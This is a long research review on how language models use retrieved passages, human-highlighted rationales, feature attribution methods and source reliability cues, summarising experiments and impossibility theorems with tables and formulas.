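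In the most direct test, a filter selected passages before the model read them. Human annotators confirmed that the filter tended to keep passages with useful evidence. Qwen and Claude then graded the resulting answers. Qwen rated them better than those produced without the filter, while Claude found essentially no improvement. Both graded the same answers, so they disagreed only because they measure quality differently. Knowing that a passage contains good evidence is therefore not enough to know that a model will answer better with it.

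### Random documents that seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding random documents to a model's input raised accuracy by up to 35%. If models generally benefited from text that no person would call relevant, human relevance judgments would be a poor guide to which text to give a model.

They gave four small models 10,000 questions from an open version of Natural Questions, each with its gold passage, then added passages picked at random from 21 million Wikipedia extracts. With the gold passage next to the question, Llama 2 scored 56.4% with no random passages, 48.6% with one and 58.6% with 14. MPT, a weaker model, rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon got worse. When the random passages stood between the gold passage and the question, Llama 2 fell to 34.7% with 18 of them.

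The 35% figure comes from a more realistic test, in which Llama 2 read four search results that might not contain the answer. Adding 15 random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a gain of about seven points, which is 35% of the low starting score. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that when a model has too little text, its attention may become so concentrated that its output degenerates, and that random text prevents this.

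Later the same year, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, looked for the effect and did not find it. They used 948 ambiguous factual questions, each with five gold documents, and added five more documents at varying levels of similarity to the question. None of these additions improved on the gold documents alone. However, they placed the added documents after the gold ones, nearer the question. Llama 2 had also lost accuracy with that order in the original study, so their result doesn't contradict the original claim.

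Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues settled most of the matter in *The Powerless Noise* (July 2026). They repeated the original experiment, got almost the same numbers, and then changed its settings one at a time. The original instruction told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), or to write "NO-RES" if no document contained one. The software cut off every output after 15 tokens. The original experimenters also supplied the prompt as plain text, without the chat format that models such as Llama 2's chat version learn in training.

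The table shows results for two models as each change is added to the ones above it. It compares the percentage of correct answers when the model gets only the gold passage with the percentage when 14 random passages come before the gold passage.

| Settings | Llama 2, gold alone | Llama 2, with random | Llama 3, gold alone | Llama 3, with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
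| Chat format | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit of 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Simpler instruction | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

Under the original settings, when Llama 3 was given only the gold passage, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by a fragment of the instruction. Random passages appear to more than quadruple the model's accuracy because they made this malfunction rarer, not because they helped it understand the gold passage.

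In the chat format, both models tended to begin with a phrase such as "The answer can be found in Document" and reach the 15-token limit before they gave the answer. Raising the limit fixed most of this, but random passages still seemed to help Llama 2. With the gold passage alone, just over half of its wrong answers included "NO-RES", even though the passage contained the answer. The final instruction omitted both "NO-RES" and the request for five tokens. Five of the study's six models received this instruction, and all five scored 0.2 to 2.6 points lower with 14 random passages than with none.

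Random passages may still improve accuracy slightly in some settings. Under a softer instruction, Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from them, while the other four models lost accuracy. Mazuryk and colleagues also conclude that compressing the original models to 4-bit numbers did not cause the effect, but only MPT's results clearly support this. With 16-bit numbers in the original software, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 60.9% with the gold passage alone to 53.6% with 14 random ones added.

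These results show another limit of the utility formula, which includes only the passage, the model and the question. Llama 3's accuracy with the same gold passages ranged from 14.6% to 87.0% across the settings in the table. A tester who measured utility under the original settings would have concluded that most gold passages were useless to Llama 3, when the instruction and the output limit had caused the low accuracy.

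### Passages on the right topic without the answer

Cuconasu and colleagues also found in their 2024 study that the most harmful additions were distracting documents, which closely resemble the question but don't contain the answer. An assessor who labels by topic could easily judge them relevant. Adding one distracting document to the gold passage cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%, and adding 18 cut it to 37.8%.

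Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced this damage under the original settings, but they tested the new instructions and longer limit only with random documents, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. Leto and colleagues, who used a different prompt, found little damage. Adding close but non-gold search results to the gold documents lowered one model's score from 50.7% to 49.9%, a drop within the margin of error, and less similar documents did at least as much harm.

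Experiments by Zhang and colleagues point the other way on two of three datasets. Adding the top 20 search results to the human gold passages lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 67.3% to 59.9% on Natural Questions and from 64.9% to 43.8% on MS MARCO. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose by about a point. The MS MARCO figure may overstate the harm, because its expected answers come from a single reference answer and the extra passages could contain other valid ones.

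## Comparing words people highlight with words that change a model's output

A passage that improves an answer may contain hundreds of words, and the model may have used only a few of them. To compare people with models word by word, researchers ask people to highlight the words that justify a label, called a human rationale, and then test whether those words change a model's output. Most of these tests use classification, where the model picks one of a few labels, because researchers can then measure how the probability of the chosen label changes. Explanations written as free text require different tests.

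### How people mark rationales

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets containing human rationales and provides a common way to score explanations. The datasets include film reviews labelled positive or negative, claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER), and questions whose answers depend on several sentences of a text (MultiRC). People marked single words in some datasets and whole sentences in others.

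The words people highlight depend partly on their instructions. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence for an implication, and at least one in each sentence for a contradiction. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. A model without these rules may reach the same label from other words.

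The comparison also depends on whether people mark all the evidence or only enough to justify the label. A long film review may contain ten complaints, any one of which justifies the label "negative". If the annotator stops after three and the model relied on the seventh, the comparison will show a mismatch even though the model used good evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for complete annotations on part of the test data.

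Cohen's kappa between annotators ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, well above the roughly 0.3 that Parry and colleagues found for relevance labels. Some of this agreement is an artefact, because on three datasets kappa compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own choices. The 0.85 also comes from only 24 documents.

### Removing the rationale or keeping only the rationale

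ERASER uses two measures of faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its chosen label given the full text x. Let m(x∖r) be the probability of the same label when the rationale r is removed, and m(r) the probability given only the rationale.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the prediction fell when the rationale was removed. Despite its name, the sufficiency score is better when it is low, which means the prediction fell little when only the rationale was kept.

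The insurer's model from earlier shows why both measures are useful. Suppose it gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 on the full file, and the claims officer highlights the clause that excludes slow leaks. Without the clause, the probability falls to 0.2, so comprehensiveness is 0.7, a high score. When the model reads the clause alone, with no postcode, the probability is only 0.3, so sufficiency is 0.6, a poor score. The refusal may therefore also have depended on something the officer didn't highlight, although the probability may have dropped partly because a file with only one clause is so unusual.

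Many explanation methods score every word instead of selecting a few. DeYoung and colleagues turn these scores into rationales by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, then average the results across the five cutoffs.

### Attention, gradients and leave-one-out

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes information between words. Attention weights set the proportions of the mix, so a tester can rank words by the weight they receive. But each word's list soon contains information from neighbouring words, so a large weight on "film" may bring in information about "dull", two words earlier. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this mixing is why attention weights are poor evidence of what a model used.

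Gradient methods measure a slope, which is how fast the probability of the label changes when the numbers that represent a word change very slightly. The simplest version, often called saliency, uses the size of the slope. Another, Input×Gradient, multiplies the slope by the word's numbers. Deleting or replacing a word is a large change, but a slope describes only tiny ones.

Applied to single words, leave-one-out scores each word by subtracting the model's probability without that word from m(x), its probability on the full text. This score is the comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale. The method needs a separate run for every word. A related method, LIME, makes many varied edits to the text, then fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each word contributed.

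DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME on the same trained models. "Agreement" in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a method ranks every word people highlighted above every word they didn't.

| Method | Film reviews, agreement | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | MultiRC, agreement | MultiRC, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, agreement | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness |
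|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews and MultiRC, the closer a method came to human highlights, the less its chosen words affected the prediction. The same pattern appeared on a third dataset, but on e-SNLI and FEVER, LIME did best on both measures. Someone who chose an explanation method because its highlights look right would sometimes pick the least faithful of the three. However, LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness, the measure of how much the chosen words affect the prediction, because LIME's scores and comprehensiveness are both calculated by editing the text.

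### Human highlights under the same tests

DeYoung and colleagues used human rationales as a standard for agreement but did not test whether models depended on them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, did this for six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a neural network that was the most accurate of the four. They reversed the sufficiency score, so that higher is better:

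reversed sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r))

The human highlights often scored poorly. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simpler, less accurate models.

A low sufficiency score can come from a flaw in the annotator's highlights or in the model. In one FEVER example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The highlights left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In an e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" in the other. Those words are enough for any reader to see the contradiction, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model hadn't learned that they conflict.

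Scores also varied with the label. In a set of Wikipedia comments, annotators had highlighted personal attacks, so harmless comments often had no highlights. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even when it reads an empty text. The empty rationale for one harmless comment therefore scored 0.97 on reversed sufficiency and 0 on comprehensiveness, although it contained nothing. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the largest change that was possible:

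normalised comprehensiveness = (m(x) − m(x∖r)) / (m(x) − m(∅))

Here m(∅) is the probability of the label on an empty text. After the correction, the gap between "supports" and "refutes" on FEVER mostly disappeared, so most of it had come from the model's default answer. The gaps between labels on film reviews and on MultiRC remained.

Sufficiency was also poor partly because the highlighted fragments differed from the full texts the original model was trained on. Carton and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa on highlighted words alone. When both models read only highlights, the second was more accurate on four datasets, by a wide margin on e-SNLI. The highlights in those datasets contained more usable evidence than the original model's scores had suggested. This doesn't show that the original model used that evidence, because retraining produced a different model.

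They also removed random words from the highlights to see how quickly each score fell. For film reviews and personal attacks, the remaining highlights still supported the prediction, and leaving just a few highlighted words in the text while removing the others was enough to restore it. This was because people had highlighted redundant evidence. For questions about a document, the highlighted words depended more on one another.

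### Asking a model to highlight its own reasons

A tester can ask a chat model to label a text and then ask which words justify the label, as the annotators did. Two studies from 2024 compared these self-explanations with attribution scores and human highlights, and their main results conflict.

In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested four open models on sentences from film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and on news articles that annotators had checked for signs of forced labour. They attributed each answer to the input words using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's score for its answer and passes shares of that score backwards through the network until every input word has a share.

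On the English reviews, kappa between self-explanations and human highlights was 0.53 to 0.60 for three models and about 0.33 for the fourth, Mixtral. Kappa between LRP and human highlights was mostly near zero. Agreement between self-explanations and human highlights was generally lower on the news articles, ranging from 0.06 to 0.16 for "abuse of vulnerability", a vague category, and from 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence.

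Without a word limit, the models returned about 80% of the words in the reviews, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle then helped the models by telling each one the maximum number of words to return, based on the human annotation.

Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness by masking the words that each method had chosen and measuring how far the probability of the correct label fell. Self-explanations, LRP and human highlights did about equally well. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification, because they match human highlights more closely than LRP does and are no less faithful.

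That conclusion depends on how accurate LRP was, and masking the words it scored highest had only a limited effect on the model's output. Brandl and Eberle found that these words were usually in the task instruction, such as the question or the definition of forced labour, while people could highlight only the review or article. If a model's answer depends on the wording of the question, LRP's high scores for those words would be correct, but they would not count as agreement with people.

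Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found the opposite ranking. They masked the chosen words and counted how often the predicted label changed. At first this test did not work on e-SNLI and FEVER because the models were so bad at the tasks. Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered that the first sentence implied the second for more than 80% of e-SNLI pairs. For Llama 2 and Mistral, masking every word of both sentences changed no predictions, so no choice of words could have scored well on the test.

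They then fine-tuned the three open models, training them further on each task. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI predictions that changed afterwards. Except in the last row, the aim was to mask the same number of words as people had highlighted.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Best attribution method | 50.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
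| Human highlights | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 |

In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the best attribution method was a gradient method, and it beat self-explanations. On e-SNLI, attention did little better than random words for the two Llama models, but for Mistral, masking the words it picked changed 43.7% of predictions, close to the gradient methods. Self-explanations from Mistral and Llama 3 did worse than random words, but this may overstate how badly they chose, because models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer words to mask.

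Masking the words people highlighted changed at least as many predictions as masking those chosen by any automatic method in eight of the nine combinations, even though the annotators were explaining the correct label and had never seen the model. On e-SNLI, masking the human highlights changed about half of the predictions, compared with just over a quarter for random words. This is good evidence that fine-tuned models often use the words people consider important. A competent model should use them, since masking "motorcycles" and "cars", for example, removes the contrast that made a pair of sentences contradictory.

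The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. Fayyaz and colleagues also used short biographies from which a model had to identify a medical occupation. This task is the closest match to Brandl and Eberle's film reviews because the three open models were 83% to 90% accurate on it before fine-tuning. With the number of words fixed, self-explanations were closer to human highlights than any attribution method was, for all three models. The results for faithfulness were mixed. Attribution did better for Mistral and Llama 2, but self-explanations did better for Llama 3, changing 37% of predictions compared with 29% for attribution.

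Fine-tuning probably explains part of the remaining difference, because it teaches a model to label text but not to explain the labels. On e-SNLI, the overlap between Llama 3's self-explanations and human highlights fell from an F1 score of 43 to 30 during fine-tuning, while Input×Gradient's overlap rose from 45 to 49. The choice of examples also matters. Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only when the model answered correctly, which excludes the cases where it was most likely to have relied on something a person would reject.

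### Comparing highlights with random words

A drop in probability is hard to interpret without knowing how far it would have dropped for any other words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build this comparison into the score. In their example, a model reads "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.78. Its attention weights pick out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words, the probability is 0.72, and with an empty text it is 0.50. The share of the prediction signal that the rationale keeps is

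(m(r) − m(∅)) / (m(x) − m(∅)) = (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

This is essentially the normalised sufficiency that Carton and colleagues proposed. The new step is to repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of words, each the same size as the rationale. The rationale scores better than 46 of them, a win rate of 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty call this strong faithfulness, but their significance test gives p = (1 + 4) / (50 + 1) = 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A five-word phrase cannot give a much lower p-value, because it has only ten possible pairs of words, so about one random pair in ten will be the highlighted pair itself. Convincing results require longer texts or many examples combined.

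The result also depends on whether the other words are deleted or replaced. Because deletion can produce unnatural input, Basu and Chakraborty ran a second version in which they replaced the other words with text from unrelated examples. In their illustration, this puts "gorgeous" and "seductive" alongside competing words such as "slow" and "familiar", and the win rate falls from 92% to 44%.

They applied both versions to seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks and on sentiment in six other languages. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2's attention scores on e-SNLI, which had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion but 42.6% under replacement. A tester would have called these explanations faithful after using only deletion, but worse than random after using only replacement. Neither edit is clearly the right one, because deletion produces odd fragments and replacement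 can introduce words that support another label.

Most gaps were far smaller, with a median of 1.7 percentage points for attention across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task. Gradient scores for the same Llama model on e-SNLI had win rates of 83.7% and 83.4%, so the gradient result doesn't depend on the edit.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that in 18 of 56 English combinations under deletion, the explanation did worse than random words. In half of those 18, the win rate was between 45% and 50%, which is close enough to chance that it is fairer to call them no better than random. GPT-2's attention win rate on film reviews also varied with prompt wording, from 43% to 73% across five ways of asking the same question.

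### Whether the studies conflict

ICE found almost no correlation between overlap with human rationales and faithfulness. For three models on e-SNLI, each tested with attention and gradient scores, all six correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that plausibility and faithfulness are independent. This seems to contradict Fayyaz and colleagues, who found that human highlights strongly affected predictions on the same dataset.

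The studies tested different things. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the words people had highlighted and checked whether the prediction changed. Basu and Chakraborty tested words chosen by an attribution method, and checked whether the method did better on examples where its choices overlapped more with the human ones. Both results can be true if a model relies on the human-highlighted words and also on several others. Masking the highlighted words will then often change the model's answer, but an attribution method can find influential words that the annotator didn't highlight.

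The studies also edited the text differently. Fayyaz and colleagues removed the chosen words and kept the rest, as in a comprehensiveness test, while Basu and Chakraborty kept the chosen words and removed or replaced the rest, as in a sufficiency test. The insurer's exclusion clause passes the first test but fails the second.

The correlations are also weaker evidence of independence than they look. Each is based on 351 to 493 examples, so most of them are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.1. The sentences are short, so the top 20% of words is only three or four words. Overlap can therefore take only a few values, which makes any relationship harder to detect. GPT-2, one of the three models, was 31% to 34% accurate on e-SNLI in the study's test of prompt wordings, which is about chance for three labels. When a model is close to guessing, there is little reason to expect human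 reasons for the correct label to match whatever drives its answers.

A stronger test would apply ICE's comparison with random words to human highlights, using both edits and models that do the task well. All the models in ICE are small by the standards of late 2026, and Fayyaz and colleagues could test faithfulness only on open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to current models. The dependence on the edit is more likely to persist because it is a property of the test.

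The two studies' results really do conflict on whether self-explanations rank above attribution, at least for faithfulness. The ranking changes with the task, the attribution method and the amount of fine-tuning, and the studies differ in all three.

### An impossibility result for attribution scores

Experiments can only find that a particular method fails on particular models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit for a family of methods that includes two of the most popular. SHAP applies Shapley values to the features of an input. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input b, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x:

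φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here f is the model and φⱼ is the score of feature j. Both methods have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its output on the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs).
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own effect.

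These properties make the scores depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the input. In an invented example, a loan model's output depends only on income. An applicant with an income of 40,000 gets 0.6, and so does the baseline, an income of 20,000. Completeness therefore requires income's score to be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. That score is the same whether the output near 40,000 is rising, falling or flat. If the baseline output were 0.1, income would score 0.5, even if the model's outputs near 40,000 stayed the same.

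The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the input and differently elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has behaviour A or behaviour B near an input, for example whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. The tester sees only the attribution scores. Let specificity be the lowest probability of answering "A" across all models with behaviour A, and sensitivity the lowest probability of answering "B" across all models with behaviour B. Then

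specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The main step of Bilodeau and colleagues' proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. They can therefore pick a model with behaviour A and a model with behaviour B that have the same score. Because the scores match, the tester must answer "B" with the same probability t for both models, and so is right about the first with probability 1 − t and about the second with probability t. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would for a coin flip, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

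This rules out some common inferences. Researchers studying cancer trials had inferred from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this does not follow. A positive score also does not mean that increasing a feature will increase the output.

The guarantee fails in the worst case, which leaves open how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none trained on text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The proof is for features that vary continuously, and they expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values, but a word that is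 either present or absent has only two.

The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. They also show that a tester can get a reliable answer by changing the input and rerunning the model many times. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real influence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The theorem therefore limits what a tester can infer from a summary score but does not rule out testing the model directly.

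Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a second impossibility result in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When features carry much the same information, no method can rank them all, reflect each model accurately and give the same ranking whenever someone retrains the model. Training the same kind of model twice on the same data, with different random starting points, can produce two models of similar quality that rely on different features from a pair of similar features. An accurate ranking must therefore differ between the two models. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had SHAP rankings that were unstable in this way.

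Their solution is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models. The average is stable, but interchangeable features tie, so it can't be used to tell which one a particular model relied on. Human highlights have a similar limitation. They are the same for every version of the model, so they may match what one version used and miss what an equally accurate version used.

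## Changing features of a source to see which ones sway a model

Suppose a surveyor tells an insurer that a leak was slow, while the plumber reports a sudden burst. A claims officer deciding which to believe might ask who has been right more often, who saw the pipe, and whether the figures in each report make sense. The insurer's AI model may decide in some other way. To find out which cues sway a model, experimenters write conflicting texts and change one cue at a time, such as a source's track record. In a related method, they plant hints in a prompt and test whether the model's written reasoning mentions them.

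### Similarity and style in web pages

An early experiment of this kind found that models favoured text that closely matched the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to use only those passages. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages and showed each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave that passage's answer.

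Passages closer in meaning to the question won much more often for every model except GPT-4. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference. Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. They raised the win rate substantially by adding an opening line that said the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more objective, had no effect or lowered the win rate, compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

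They conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that people find important. The evidence for the second claim is indirect, because it comes from earlier studies of how people judge websites rather than from human judgments of these passages. Some of the style edits rewrote the whole passage, which may have weakened its argument. One of the successful edits added a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, which would probably help a human reader too.

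The same study asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little to do with which passages won.

Models do respond to signs of quality in some settings. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o a single piece of evidence. The models expressed more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, or when it was more detailed or more recent. Their accuracy did not always rise with their confidence.

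### Swapping two sources' track records

A model might ignore a source's reliability because it can't tell which source is more reliable, or because it can tell but doesn't use this when answering. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested these two explanations separately, using 500 fictional scenarios and 13 models.

In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00. Later, one observer's report supports the upper cabinet (A) and another's supports the lower cabinet (B). The model also receives the results of eight earlier reports from each observer. In one version, A's observer was right seven times out of eight and B's observer four times. The other version swaps these records and changes nothing else. The model must answer two questions in separate requests: which observer had the better record, and which location the evidence better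 supports for the binder at 14:00.

The swap effect measures how far the exchange moves the second answer:

swap effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it

GPT-6 Sol chose B in every scenario where B's source had the better record and in none where A's source did, a swap effect of 100 points. GPT-5.4's effect was 6.3 points on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, so giving B's source the better record added about 19 choices of B. Qwen3.8-27B made the same choices whichever source had the better record. All three models identified the better source almost perfectly.

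| Model | Identified the better source | Track-record swap | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

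The last two columns show the result of the same subtraction for two other cues, event time and text order. For event time, the experimenters changed whether the report supporting B described 12:00 or 08:00. A report about 08:00 is older than the trusted record, so it should count for little. For text order, they changed which side came first in the prompt. A negative number means the model favoured the side that came last.

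Zhang and colleagues do not define a correct answer for these conflicts, but the track records can be converted to odds. Taken at face value, a source that is right seven times out of eight supports its answer at odds of 7 to 1, while a source that is right half the time on a two-way question adds no evidence. On the two reports alone, the odds are therefore 7 to 1 for A in one version and 7 to 1 for B in the other. If a model's choice never changes, either the records don't affect it or something else outweighs them. That could be reasonable, because the scenario also includes the trusted 10:00 record, and the observers' evidence shows only part of the binder's identifier. Neither detail justifies Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to the order of the paragraphs, which carries no information about the binder. Its choices moved 44 points with that order but barely moved with the track records.

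Failure to identify the better source doesn't explain these results. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B identified the better source in both versions, its swap effect was still 0.7 points. But identifying the better source is an easier test than it sounds. When both observers had the same record, Qwen3.8-27B recognised the tie in at most 3% of cases, while GPT-6 Sol recognised it in 99%. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B gave both observers' exact counts correctly only 36% of the time. And because identifying the better source and choosing a location were separate questions, the model may not have compared the records at all when it chose a location.

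Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with reasoning mode switched off, but used the providers' settings for models such as GPT-6 Sol. Some of the difference between the models at the top and bottom of the table may come from those settings.

A model can show a small swap effect and still be careful about evidence in other ways. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 1.3 points when a second messenger passed on the same observation, but by 75 points when the second messenger passed on a separate one, a distinction that a careful person would also make. GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 42 points in that test but by 0.7 in another test of independent evidence, which arranged the reports differently. These numbers measure how a model responds to a particular arrangement of reports, so they can't be treated as fixed weights.

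An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed any of this, because every model in the table was right at least 96.8% of the time when a trusted record settled where the binder was at 14:00.

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

If a model can find the better track record when asked, changing the prompt might make it use that record. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three Qwen models by adding text just before the final question. The table shows the swap effect in percentage points across all 500 scenarios.

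| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Same facts arranged as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger plus a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The restated facts were already in the scenario given to the two larger models, and arranging those facts as a ledger made little further difference. Adding the rule increased the ledger's effect by 39 and 47 points. The rule, which favoured neither answer, was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events, and not to decide by text order alone.

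The 9B model still ignored track records, although the rule made it respond more strongly to independent evidence. This experiment did not include Qwen3.8-27B. In an earlier test on 300 scenarios, adding the exact counts of correct reports raised the swap effect to 21.7 and 23.0 points for the other two 27B models but left Qwen3.8-27B at 0.

The irrelevant text alone reduced Qwen3.5-27B's text-order effect from 41.8 to 16.0 points, and restating the facts reduced it further to 6.6. Without the irrelevant text as a control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from restating the facts.

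Making reliability explicit does not guarantee that a model will use it properly, either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with the pick of a predictor, and changed only the predictor's stated reliability. With four options and a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule for updating on evidence multiplies the odds of the picked option by

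3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25% this equals 1, so the pick gives the model no information. At r = 0 it equals 0, so the model should rule out the picked option. But the two models tested, one Gemma and one Qwen, moved substantially towards the picked option in both cases.

Real sources rarely come with a reliability score, so a model usually has to estimate one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' own reliability scores correlated at only 0.41 with outside ratings of the same sources. Larger and newer models were better at telling true information from false, but no better at giving more weight to reliable sources.

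### Impossible statistics

A reader can also judge a source by checking whether its figures are possible. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether six models do this. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then had to give a single number. In one version, a senior partner put a company's customer retention at 85%, a bank at 82%, a customer at 80% and an analyst at 49%.

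The experimenters varied only how the analyst's claim was presented. It could be a bare claim, or it could describe a sensible method using 2,400 accounts. The description could come with a valid 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%, or with an impossible one of 48.97% to 49.03%. For a simple sample of 2,400, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) ≈ 0.02

or 2 percentage points either way. A margin of 0.03 points would need more than 10 million accounts.

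They measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the mean of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one case with the impossible interval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated "around 52-55%". The analyst's figure was 49 and the mean of the other sources was 82.3, so an estimate of 55 gives (55 − 82.3) / (49 − 82.3) = 0.82. The model had called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, but still decided to give the analyst's figure significant weight.

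When the analyst was alone in disagreeing, impossible statistics had about 74% of the added pull of valid ones:

(SPI with impossible statistics − SPI with no statistics) / (SPI with valid statistics − SPI with no statistics) ≈ 0.74

If valid statistics raised the index by 0.20, for example, impossible ones would raise it by about 0.15. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader would give a claim with impossible statistics no more credit than a claim with no statistics. Technical language alone didn't have this effect. When the analyst described a method that didn't suit the task, the claim had little more influence than a bare assertion.

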